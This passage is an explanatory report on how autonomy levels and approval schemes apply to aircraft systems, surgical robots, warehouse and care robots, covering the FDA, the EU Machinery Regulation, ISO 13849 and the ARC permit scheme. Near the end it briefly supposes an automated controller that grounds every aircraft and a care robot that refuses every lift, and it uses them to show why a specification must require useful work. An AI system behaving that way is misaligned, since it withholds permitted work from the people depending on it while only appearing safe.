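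Giving people final authority can also cause an accident. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the collision warning system on a Tupolev airliner issued an instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told the crew to descend. They followed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew were following their own system's instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A rule that people must always decide would not have helped here, although the pilots' association is right that crews need to understand what a machine is doing.

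EASA's conference paper covers part of the problem. It states that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The AI levels do not include that test, so a system is at 2A if the crew can override it, whether they have 16 seconds or an hour to do so.

The right to override should count as a safeguard only if trials show that ordinary crews notice the system's error and correct it in the time available. Otherwise, the assessor should judge severity as though nobody will intervene. For some landing functions, that would mean assurance level A or B, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning. For a diversion, a simple independent check might be enough. Before the aircraft turns, conventional software could reject any airport that has too short a runway or that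 the aircraft can't reach with its fuel reserve intact.

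## Surgical robots

Most surgical robots are remote-controlled instruments. A surgeon using Intuitive's da Vinci system sits at a console and moves hand controls, and thin instruments inside the patient copy the movements. A few robots do part of an operation by themselves, such as shaping a bone to take an artificial knee. Stopping is a worse fallback for a surgical robot than for a train, because the patient may be bleeding and somebody has to finish the operation.

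### One row of stitches at six levels

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, modelled on SAE's levels for cars. It uses stitching to illustrate level 2. The table below extends the example to the other levels, with a surgeon closing a cut in the bowel.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements, perhaps on a smaller scale | Sews every stitch |
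| 1: robot assistance | Guides the movement, for instance by resisting if the needle strays | Sews every stitch |
| 2: task autonomy | Sews along a line that the surgeon has marked | Marks the line, starts the robot, watches and steps in if necessary |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Works out where the stitches should go, then sews them | Selects one of several plans, or approves the robot's choice |
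| 4: high autonomy | Also makes medical decisions, such as removing a damaged piece of bowel first | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee |
| 5: full autonomy | Does the whole operation | Nothing |

At level 2 the surgeon no longer controls the robot continuously, as at level 1, but can still start and interrupt it. At level 3 the surgeon also chooses between plans made by the robot or approves a single plan. Yang and colleagues put both tasks at this level, although choosing requires the surgeon to compare the plans and approving may take only one press of a button. At level 4 the surgeon's role may be limited to watching.

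A surgical robot's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how closely anyone supervises it. Yang and colleagues expect the surgeon to monitor the robot's stitching at level 2. They write that a level 3 robot can work "without close oversight", but at level 4 they again have a doctor supervise the robot.

### Forty-nine robots on the American market

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed on the market. They searched two FDA databases for decisions made from January 2015 to December 2023, along with a register of device models. One researcher screened 37,981 records, and the team matched the 1,620 relevant documents to 49 robots. They left out machines that need no incision, such as radiotherapy robots.

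| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 do different jobs. TSolution One plans how to shape a bone for a new hip or knee and then mills it while the surgeon watches. Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from a prostate and positions the needle guide. ARTAS iX selects and removes hair follicles for transplanting.

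Lee and colleagues had to work from the FDA's public summaries and the makers' websites, which don't systematically set out who approves what. Some of this evidence is advertising, such as the ARTAS iX maker's description of machine learning that brings "continuous improvement". The FDA's summary for that robot doesn't mention machine learning. The same discrepancy exists for two other robots, and Lee and colleagues did not try to explain it. They also don't report whether independent raters would have given the robots the same levels.

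The two scales can grade the same robot differently. Yang and colleagues' original scale puts remote-controlled robots at level 0, meaning no autonomy. Lee and colleagues keep level 0 for surgery without a robot and put remote control at level 1, so the 42 robots at level 1 include some that the original scale would put at level 0. A robot that selects one plan and waits for approval is at level 3 on the original scale but matches Lee and colleagues' description of level 4.

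Bone-milling robots can be graded anywhere from level 2 to level 4. *Surgery 4.0* describes milling as a level 4 action because the robot removes bone by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. Lee and colleagues put one bone-milling robot, TSolution One, at level 3 because its software designs the plan. Someone who looked only at the milling could argue for level 2, since the robot is carrying out a programmed sequence.

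Details also get lost when other papers cite the levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6 per cent of cleared robots are at level 3, but gives suturing as an example of what these robots can do, although none of the three sutures.

### Degree of autonomy in IEC TR 60601-4-1

The IEC's guidance on autonomy in medical equipment, IEC TR 60601-4-1, is a technical report that helps manufacturers apply the general safety standard for such equipment. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, explain that the report describes a machine's degree of autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. They present the six surgical levels as a simplification of this scheme.

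Assigning each function to either the surgeon or the machine gives 16 possible combinations, too many for six levels to distinguish. The bone-milling robot is also easier to describe by function. The machine generates the plan and mills the bone, the surgeon accepts or changes the plan, and both monitor the work. Raters who disagree about the robot's level could probably agree on this description.

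IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) treats the degree of autonomy as one consideration in the manufacturer's risk management, alongside the intended use. Whatever the degree, the manufacturer must design equipment that poses no unacceptable risk throughout its life. For equipment with a higher degree of autonomy, the guidance covers the operator's situation awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction. The experiments on supervisors tried to measure these abilities.

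The guidance also includes six worked examples, among them a robot that reshapes bone and an automated defibrillator. For each one, the IEC classifies the degree of autonomy and then separately examines how that degree affects risk management. The guidance offers three methods of classification (descriptive, binary and weighted), so anyone who quotes a degree should also name the method.

### How the FDA decides

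The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, which play a similar part to integrity levels but apply to the whole device. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, an FDA official's presentation, sets out the main routes to market:

- A moderate-risk device (class II) can usually follow the 510(k) route. Its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate.
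- A moderate-risk device with no predicate can follow the De Novo route, and can then serve as a predicate for later devices.
- A high-risk device (class III) normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker has to show that it is safe and effective.

The FDA judges equivalence by asking whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate device and whether any new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. In 1993 it cleared AESOP, the first surgical robot on the American market, as a class II device. According to Lee and colleagues, the agency has treated surgical robots as class II ever since.

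A surgical robot's authorisation can depend more on its intended use than on the machine itself. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that the agency has cleared surgeon-controlled robots for removing the womb or the prostate, but has authorised none for removing a breast. The agency based its clearances for operations common in cancer patients on 30 days of follow-up, which is too short to show whether patients live longer. A robot could therefore be authorised for one operation but not another at the same level of autonomy.

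The six levels play no formal part in these FDA decisions. All three level 3 robots in the review came through the 510(k) route, as equivalents of earlier devices. The De Novo route is for new types of device, but these need not be more autonomous. Four of the five robots that took it were only at level 1. A more recent example is Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which is built into the operating table and controlled by a surgeon at a console. BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) reports that the FDA authorised it through De Novo in July for various general operations.

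All three level 3 robots had clinical test data, compared with about a third of level 1 robots. The FDA may expect more evidence for autonomous functions, but three robots are too few to tell, and the kind of operation could also explain the difference.

Autonomy can still affect decisions about individual devices. Agler warns manufacturers that adding it may change a device's classification, so a product once in class II may need premarket approval. Her examples of devices with AI include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which automatically moves a camera to keep a chosen instrument centred in the picture. She places devices on a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy, without numbered levels.

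The FDA came closer to a formal rule on 24 September 2026, when it published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers topics including delays between the controls and the instruments, position control, clinical data and training. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft applies to robots under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous ones, though some of its advice may be relevant to them. A robot that mills bone while a surgeon supervises could arguably be classed as either supervised or autonomous.

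The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots on 2 and 3 December. The agenda included terminology and how to weigh benefits and risks. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

### Eight gallbladders

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). Laboratory robots have gone further. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that did one part of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon's guidance, closing a duct and an artery with clips and then cutting both.

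The robot learned from recordings of people doing the same work. Its software has two layers. The upper layer uses camera images to choose the next task, such as placing a clip, and describes it in words. The lower layer turns that description into movements. If the robot misses its grip, the upper layer can issue a correction, such as moving an arm slightly to the left.

Kim and colleagues tested a surgical robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which had been used in its training. The robot completed all 17 tasks required for each gallbladder and corrected its mistakes without anyone taking over, but people still had to change its instruments.

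The robot's level is hard to determine. No surgeon selected or approved its plan, and it decided itself when to move on and how to recover, which suggests level 4. But people had already chosen the procedure and the organ, so the whole sequence could count as one long task at level 2. Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy", meaning the robot handles a complete step of an operation.

For an assessor, the test conditions matter more than the robot's level of autonomy. The robot operated on organs from dead pigs, which don't bleed or move with breathing. It succeeded all eight times, but with 95 per cent confidence this shows only that its failure rate is no higher than 31 per cent. To show with the same confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one operation in 200, it would have to complete about 600 operations in a row without a serious error (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

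The robot's ability to correct itself is encouraging, but it has limits. The robot can let go and try again if it grips the wrong place, but it can't undo the injury if it cuts the wrong duct. An assessor would therefore want to know how often the robot starts to make an irreversible mistake and what would stop it.

Medmarc reports that a US government research agency announced up to $175.3 million in funding over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. A surgeon supervising a robot inside a blood vessel may have very little time to prevent an injury to the vessel.

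### Whether higher levels need stricter approval

Yang and colleagues argue that the risk of a harmful malfunction will grow as robots make more decisions with less human oversight. They expect that the FDA may put some future robots in class III. Lee and colleagues mention the same possibility for robots at levels 4 and 5.

Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of $31 million by the 510(k) route and $94 million with premarket approval. They also compare the time taken, 10 months against 54, but the 10 months run from filing to clearance and the 54 from first contact with the FDA until the device was on sale. The real difference in time could therefore be much smaller.

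The argument for stricter approval at higher levels of autonomy is weakest when it compares different operations. The FDA has received reports of injuries and deaths involving robots that surgeons control directly. Most of the reports it receives concern malfunctions, generally without injury, and it cautions that reports can be inaccurate and may not show that the device caused the harm. But an instrument that jams or moves wrongly beside a major artery could kill a patient even if the surgeon controls every movement. ARTAS iX, a hair-transplant robot, is two levels higher, and its worst likely failure is damage to the scalp. If the FDA set its requirements by level alone, it would examine ARTAS iX more strictly than the robot used beside the artery. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific".

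The argument is stronger when two robots do the same operation. Suppose a cutter moves at 5 millimetres a second and a surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice an error and press the stop button. The cutter will travel another 7.5 millimetres, which could be enough to injure a nerve or an artery close to the bone. A surgeon guiding the cutter by hand might feel the error sooner. Agler lists this problem among the risks of autonomy, along with the tendency of clinicians to trust a machine over their own judgement. She also lists possible benefits, such as more consistent work and less fatigue, so the more autonomous robot could still be safer overall.

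More autonomy calls for extra evidence about the robot's decisions and the surgeon's chances of correcting them, in proportion to the harm an error could do.

Premarket approval might not be enough for the most autonomous surgical robots. Yang and colleagues point out that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be practising medicine, which the FDA generally doesn't regulate. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it does human surgeons. A licence would make sense for a robot that chooses treatments, but a software update could change every copy of the robot overnight, whereas a human surgeon's skills change gradually.

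Levels could be more useful for comparing a robot with its predicate. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes, each cleared as equivalent to the last, add up to a device very different from the first. For example, a company might clear a robot that follows the surgeon's plan, then a version that proposes plans, then one that selects a plan and starts after ten seconds unless the surgeon objects. Over the series, the surgeon goes from making the plan to having ten seconds to veto it. If the FDA recorded at each clearance who generates, selects and executes plans and who monitors, its reviewers could see that shift and ask for clinical evidence before it went too far.

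## Rules and proposals for approving robots

European Union law treats a warehouse robot as a machine and makes its manufacturer responsible for showing that it is safe. The present rules are in a 2006 directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace on 20 January 2027. The regulation covers most factory and warehouse robots but excludes cars, aircraft, military machines and some equipment for nuclear installations.

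### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation refers several times to machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it contains no scale of levels. Where such a machine's behaviour can also evolve, the manufacturer must:

- include in the risk assessment any hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way
- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space
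- make sure that people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe
- record data on the decisions of its safety software and keep them for a year
- where relevant, have it tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand

Manufacturers of all machines must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress, taking into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The experiments on supervision support this principle. A robot that is safe only if somebody watches it attentively for eight hours would be hard to reconcile with it.

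The rules for remote supervisors define some aspects of a supervisor's authority more precisely than most autonomy scales do. They apply to autonomous mobile machinery, which can perform all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even when following the supervisor's order. It also needs an enclosed zone, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both. Emergency stop buttons must be a backup to these measures, not a replacement.

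Under one supervision rule, a machine that needs a supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. This could cause problems for inspection robots. AutoInspect's robot, for example, continues its mission when it leaves network coverage. If a lost connection counts as an inactive supervisory function, a commercial robot of this kind would have to stop whenever it lost the signal. However, the definition of a supervisory function describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so a manufacturer could argue that short gaps are acceptable.

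### When an independent body must assess a robot

For most machines, manufacturers do the assessment themselves. For the types listed in an annex, they may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments.

The first part of the annex lists six categories of product that a notified body must always assess. Four are older kinds of equipment, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions that depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether the manufacturer sells the software separately or builds it into a machine. If the software is built in, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

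The second part includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body.

Suppose a warehouse robot receives a goal and uses machine learning to choose its route. A conventional laser scanner, bought from a supplier, stops it when someone gets too close. The manufacturer can do its own assessment of this robot, because the route planner has no safety function. A second robot is steered by remote control, but its brakes depend on camera software that keeps learning to recognise people. A notified body must assess that software, even though the second robot is far less autonomous.

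The rules are less clear for camera software that learned everything in the factory and no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" and that the term has caused considerable debate. If software that no longer changes doesn't count as self-evolving, a manufacturer that builds it into its own robot might be able to skip the notified body. A company that sells the same software as a separate person detector probably couldn't, because it would need suitable harmonised standards to do so. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, reports that none yet address AI under the Machinery Regulation.

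The EU amended the rules in July 2026 but kept the starting date of 20 January 2027. Under the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They are to reflect requirements in the EU's AI Act on matters such as training data and human oversight. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

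The new requirements will cover few robots at first. In *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, the British government explains that a machine counts as high-risk only if its AI has a safety role and the product is on the annex's list. AI that only makes a machine faster or more convenient doesn't make it high-risk, however autonomous it is.

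### The required reliability of a protective stop

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, helps engineers to work out how reliable a protective stop has to be. Its integrity levels are called performance levels and run from a, the least strict, to e. Engineers answer three questions about the harm that could follow if the function failed:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious?
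- Are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Could a person avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly ever?

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | Possible | a |
| Slight | Rare | Hardly possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Hardly possible | c |
| Serious | Rare | Possible | c |
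| Serious | Rare | Hardly possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Hardly possible | e |

Suppose a 400-kilogram robot carries shelves through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. A scanner detects people in its path and triggers the brakes. If the stop failed, the robot could crush someone's leg against a rack, so the potential injury is serious. Workers cross its path about every five minutes, which is frequent under the standard's guidance because it is more often than once in 15 minutes. The aisles are wide and people can see the robot coming, so they can usually step aside. The protective stop therefore needs level d.

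At level d, the stop must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A hundred robots that each work 6,000 hours a year work 600,000 hours in total, so the limit for the fleet is 0.6 dangerous failures a year. At level e, it is 0.06. A failure injures somebody only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the fault. The standard also sets conditions for circuit structure, self-tests and software development, so a low calculated failure rate is not enough.

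The robot's level of autonomy is not an input, just as it isn't for ECSS's software criticality categories. But the choice of route can change the inputs. If an update lets the robot take short cuts through narrow aisles, workers there may have no room to step aside, and the stop then needs performance level e. The site could instead keep people out of the robot's aisles except for two three-minute visits per shift. Exposure would then be rare, and performance level c would be enough in the wide aisles.

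The failure rate covers equipment faults, but not cases where the camera works and its software mistakes a crouching worker for a box, much as Uber's software misclassified Elaine Herzberg. An assessor therefore needs both a learned person detector's performance level and evidence of how well it recognises people.

### ARC: a permit for one robot, one task and one site

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that a robot that can do a task still needs permission to do it in a particular place. Their scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, comes from the company Wybe Labs and has three stages. First, a Google DeepMind benchmark tests whether the robot's AI model stays within physical safety limits. An independent body then scores the complete robot on eight abilities, such as correcting its own errors and recognising when it should not act. Finally, the site operator and a named responsible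 person authorise one robot to do one kind of task at one site.

The permit includes a level of autonomy. A0 is remote control, A1 assisted execution and A2 supervised work on a task. A3 is conditional autonomy and A4 limited high autonomy. A5 means working without supervision or fixed limits, and nobody can get a permit for it because Eide and Holt consider the available evidence insufficient. Other parts of the permit restrict the level:

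| Part of the permit | Grades | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact | C0: none; C1: proximity and interaction; C2: physical assistance; C3: clinical and corporeal actions | C2 allows at most A2, with live supervision; C3 allows at most A1 |
| Learning | LM0: frozen; LM1: controlled updates; LM2: learns on site; LM3: learns from a fleet | LM0 and LM1 allow at most A4, LM2 at most A3, and LM3 at most A2 unless each site controls the changes |
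| Environment | E0: controlled industrial site; E1: certified institution; E2: private home | Evidence from one class doesn't count towards a higher-numbered one |

ARC's environment classes are unrelated to the European Space Agency's levels E1 to E4.

Eide and Holt don't specify which class applies when a care robot lifts a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. The lift sounds like physical assistance, which would allow the robot to work at A2, performing the lift itself while a carer supervises. But it might also count as a "corporeal" action, especially if the patient has just had hip surgery. The limit would then be A1, and a health professional would use the robot as an instrument. Two care homes could therefore give the same robot different permits for the same lift.

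A carer supervising the lift live may notice that the patient is dizzy or still attached to a drip, and can keep the robot from starting. The carer can't help much if the lifting mechanism gives way, because a patient hanging 60 centimetres above the floor would land in about 0.35 seconds. Protection has to come from a brake that holds the load when something fails. Under ISO 13849, the brake would need performance level e, since the injury could be serious, the patient is exposed throughout every lift, and there is no way to escape. An ordinary powered hoist at A0 needs the same protection.

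The scheme's fallback rules also suit some jobs better than others. After any exception, a robot must secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait for help. These steps are reasonable for a robot carrying a lunch tray, but a robot holding a patient must first lower the person onto something, and waiting could be dangerous if the carer has been called away.

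The limits on contact are cautious but poorly supported. Eide and Holt cite a paper by Saplacan and Tørresen on older people's perceptions of social robots, which is weak evidence about how often robots drop people. The limits also don't depend on a robot's safety record, so a robot that had completed a million safe lifts would still be at A2.

For permits that don't involve physical assistance, experience matters more. Eide and Holt give example conditions for a robot at A3 that delivers meals in a care home. It must first work for at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours caused by its behaviour. It must also handle at least 98 per cent of exceptions according to the fallback rules and have no unresolved incident involving an injury or a near miss.

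A rate of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours means one intervention in 400 hours, which is too little evidence to establish the rate. Even with no interventions in 400 hours, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is no higher than 0.25 would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds are proposals that still need data.

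The result also depends on whether interventions are counted per hour of work or per calendar hour. AutoInspect's team intervened six times at the fusion reactor, which is about 31 times per 100 hours of work but 0.7 times per 100 calendar hours. Both rates are above ARC's limit, but a robot that spends most of its time charging could meet the limit when calendar hours are used and exceed it when hours of work are used.

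If a robot stops meeting its conditions, ARC automatically suspends its permit and lowers its autonomy level by one. The meal robot would drop from A3 to A2, and the lifting robot from A2 to A1. This prevents managers from ignoring bad results, but the care home must have enough staff to run the robot at the lower level. Eide and Holt don't explain whether a suspended robot may keep working at the lower level or must stop. If a robot is holding a patient, the change should wait until it has safely put the patient down.

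A near miss suspends the permit, while any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it and requires a report. Nearly every resident of a care home is vulnerable, so even a bruise could lead to revocation. This rule might discourage staff from reporting minor harm, which would deprive the scheme of evidence it relies on.

### Separate checks for reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing a robot's behaviour into three layers. The reactions layer makes quick physical adjustments, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as those of the air. The principles layer deals with unexpected situations in which following the rules might be wrong. The lifting robot could have all three:

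| Layer | Example | How an assessor could check it | Source of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keeping the patient level; stopping if the force on the sling is too high | Simulation and tests with weighted dummies | Engineering standards |
| Rules | Lifting only with a current order and with the bed's wheels locked | Mathematical proof if the rules are explicit; otherwise tests in many scenarios | Care procedures, law and the training of carers |
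| Principles | Deciding what to do when a fire alarm sounds in the middle of a lift | Checking the order of priorities; staged emergencies | Mostly professional judgement that nobody has written down |

A regulator could accept the evidence for one layer and reject the evidence for another. For example, the robot might keep patients level but still lift someone who has no order for a transfer, a problem that more tests with dummies wouldn't fix.

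Since robots take over work that people now do, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the way people qualify for it. Carers learn how to move patients safely, and their training is a source of rules for the robot. But trainers take some abilities for granted, such as recognising that a patient who has turned grey and stopped answering is in trouble. For the robot, somebody has to write these abilities down as requirements and test them. A written exam would be a poor test, because software can memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

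The specification must also state how much work the system has to do. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that prevents every collision by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, a robot that refused every lift would never drop a patient, but carers would then lift patients by hand and the care home would be no safer.

The principles layer is the hardest to approve, partly because it exists to break rules when there is a good reason. In one example, a drone about to crash should fly over a forbidden but empty area instead of coming down among people. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine with evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A lifting robot that carried a patient out of a burning room could violate that limit. The manufacturer could avoid the conflict by defining an emergency exit route in advance, but leaving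 the room would then be another rule. Principles matter only in emergencies that nobody has anticipated, which are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed limit.

It would be much harder to prove mathematically that a robot like SRT-H, which learned its gallbladder surgery from recordings, follows a rule. An assessor could test the robot in a thousand scenarios but couldn't find the rule in its software. A practical alternative is to add a small program with explicit rules that blocks forbidden actions. Engineers could then try to prove that this program works, although the proof would depend on the sensors correctly detecting, for example, whether the bed's wheels are locked.

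### Maturity and trust in spacecraft

In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) grade how far a project has progressed. They explain that levels of autonomy describe what people and machines each do, but don't address trust or readiness. The group came from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

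One scale grades the technology from 1, an idea without any code, to 9, a system proven in several space programmes. Each level has requirements for testing, the system's role, its software and how operators work with it. A second scale grades trust in the system. At levels 1 and 2, the designer finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. Testers must agree at levels 3 and 4, and operators from level 5 upwards. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts the system, including in conditions known to cause errors.

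A system's grades for maturity and trust can differ. Operators may rely too much on an immature system they trust, or switch off a mature one they distrust and lose its benefits. Neither grade depends on the level of autonomy, so a simple scheduler at E2 could be less mature than a planner at E4.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scales with a hypothetical neural network that docks one satellite with another. At readiness level 7, the real satellite flies practice runs in orbit with a partner simulated by a computer on the ground, so they can't collide. At level 8, two real satellites approach each other in stages. Before each stage, the software computes what it would do, and the operators must approve it.

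This kind of rehearsal has already worked on Mars. NASA's AEGIS software, which chooses rocks for a rover to study, at first carried out only some of the steps, and the team gradually let it do more. Similarly, a lifting robot in a care home could propose each movement while a carer operates an ordinary hoist. Before the robot lifted anybody, the carers could count how often they disagreed with its proposals. This would test the robot's choices, but not its brake or grip.

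The trust scale measures people's opinions, which can be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is how well a system can do its job. Uber's test driver in Tempe may have trusted the car more than its abilities justified. A high trust grade is therefore useful for deciding whether operators are ready for a system, but it shouldn't raise an assessor's estimate of the system's reliability.

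The readiness scale also appears to contain a drafting error. Software at level 6 must already comply with all the processes for flight code, but the description of level 7 goes back to "early prototypes", the same wording as at level 3. An assessor who followed the text literally could not grade a software project consistently.

### What each proposal lets an assessor decide

| Proposal | Decision it supports | Evidence it needs | Use described by its authors |
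|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Whether one robot may do one kind of task at one site, and how autonomously | Benchmark results, ability scores and a record of supervised work at the site | An imaginary meal-delivery robot; Wybe Labs invited comments on the permit rules until 30 November 2026 |
| Three layers | Whether reactions, rules and principles each meet their own requirements | Explicit requirements, simulations, scenario tests and, where possible, proofs | Illustrative case studies in seven fields |
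| Space readiness levels | Whether a project is ready for its next stage | Test results and the judgement of designers, testers and operators | An imaginary docking system; the authors asked readers to report how the levels worked in practice |

ARC comes closest to the decision a care home has to make, because it specifies the robot, the task and the place. It is also the least tested of the three, and two of its stages depend on scores whose reliability is uncertain. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't fully worked out how assessors should score the eight abilities or how well different assessors would agree. Their example robot averages 857 but gets only a conditional result, because its score of 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations is below the minimum of 750. Setting a minimum for each ability prevents high scores elsewhere from hiding a weakness, but another assessor might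 have given the robot 760 for the same ability, which would meet the minimum.

The three-layer framework would be more useful earlier, when engineers and regulators are deciding what the robot must do. It gives no pass mark, and writing the requirements for a single robot could take a lot of work. The readiness levels are quicker to apply and suit a manager choosing between another year of simulation and a flight test. A robot could reach a high level and still be unsuitable for a new site, because success elsewhere doesn't prove it can cope with different conditions.

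None of the three replaces an analysis of how badly someone could be hurt. ARC's contact classes grade the contact that the job requires, not what could happen by accident. The 400-kilogram warehouse robot doesn't need to touch anybody, so it belongs in class C0 and ARC's contact rules don't limit its autonomy. EASA avoids this gap by setting a separate assurance level based on how severe a failure would be. ARC would have to rely on standards such as ISO 13849 for that, and the warehouse would still need a protective stop at level d.
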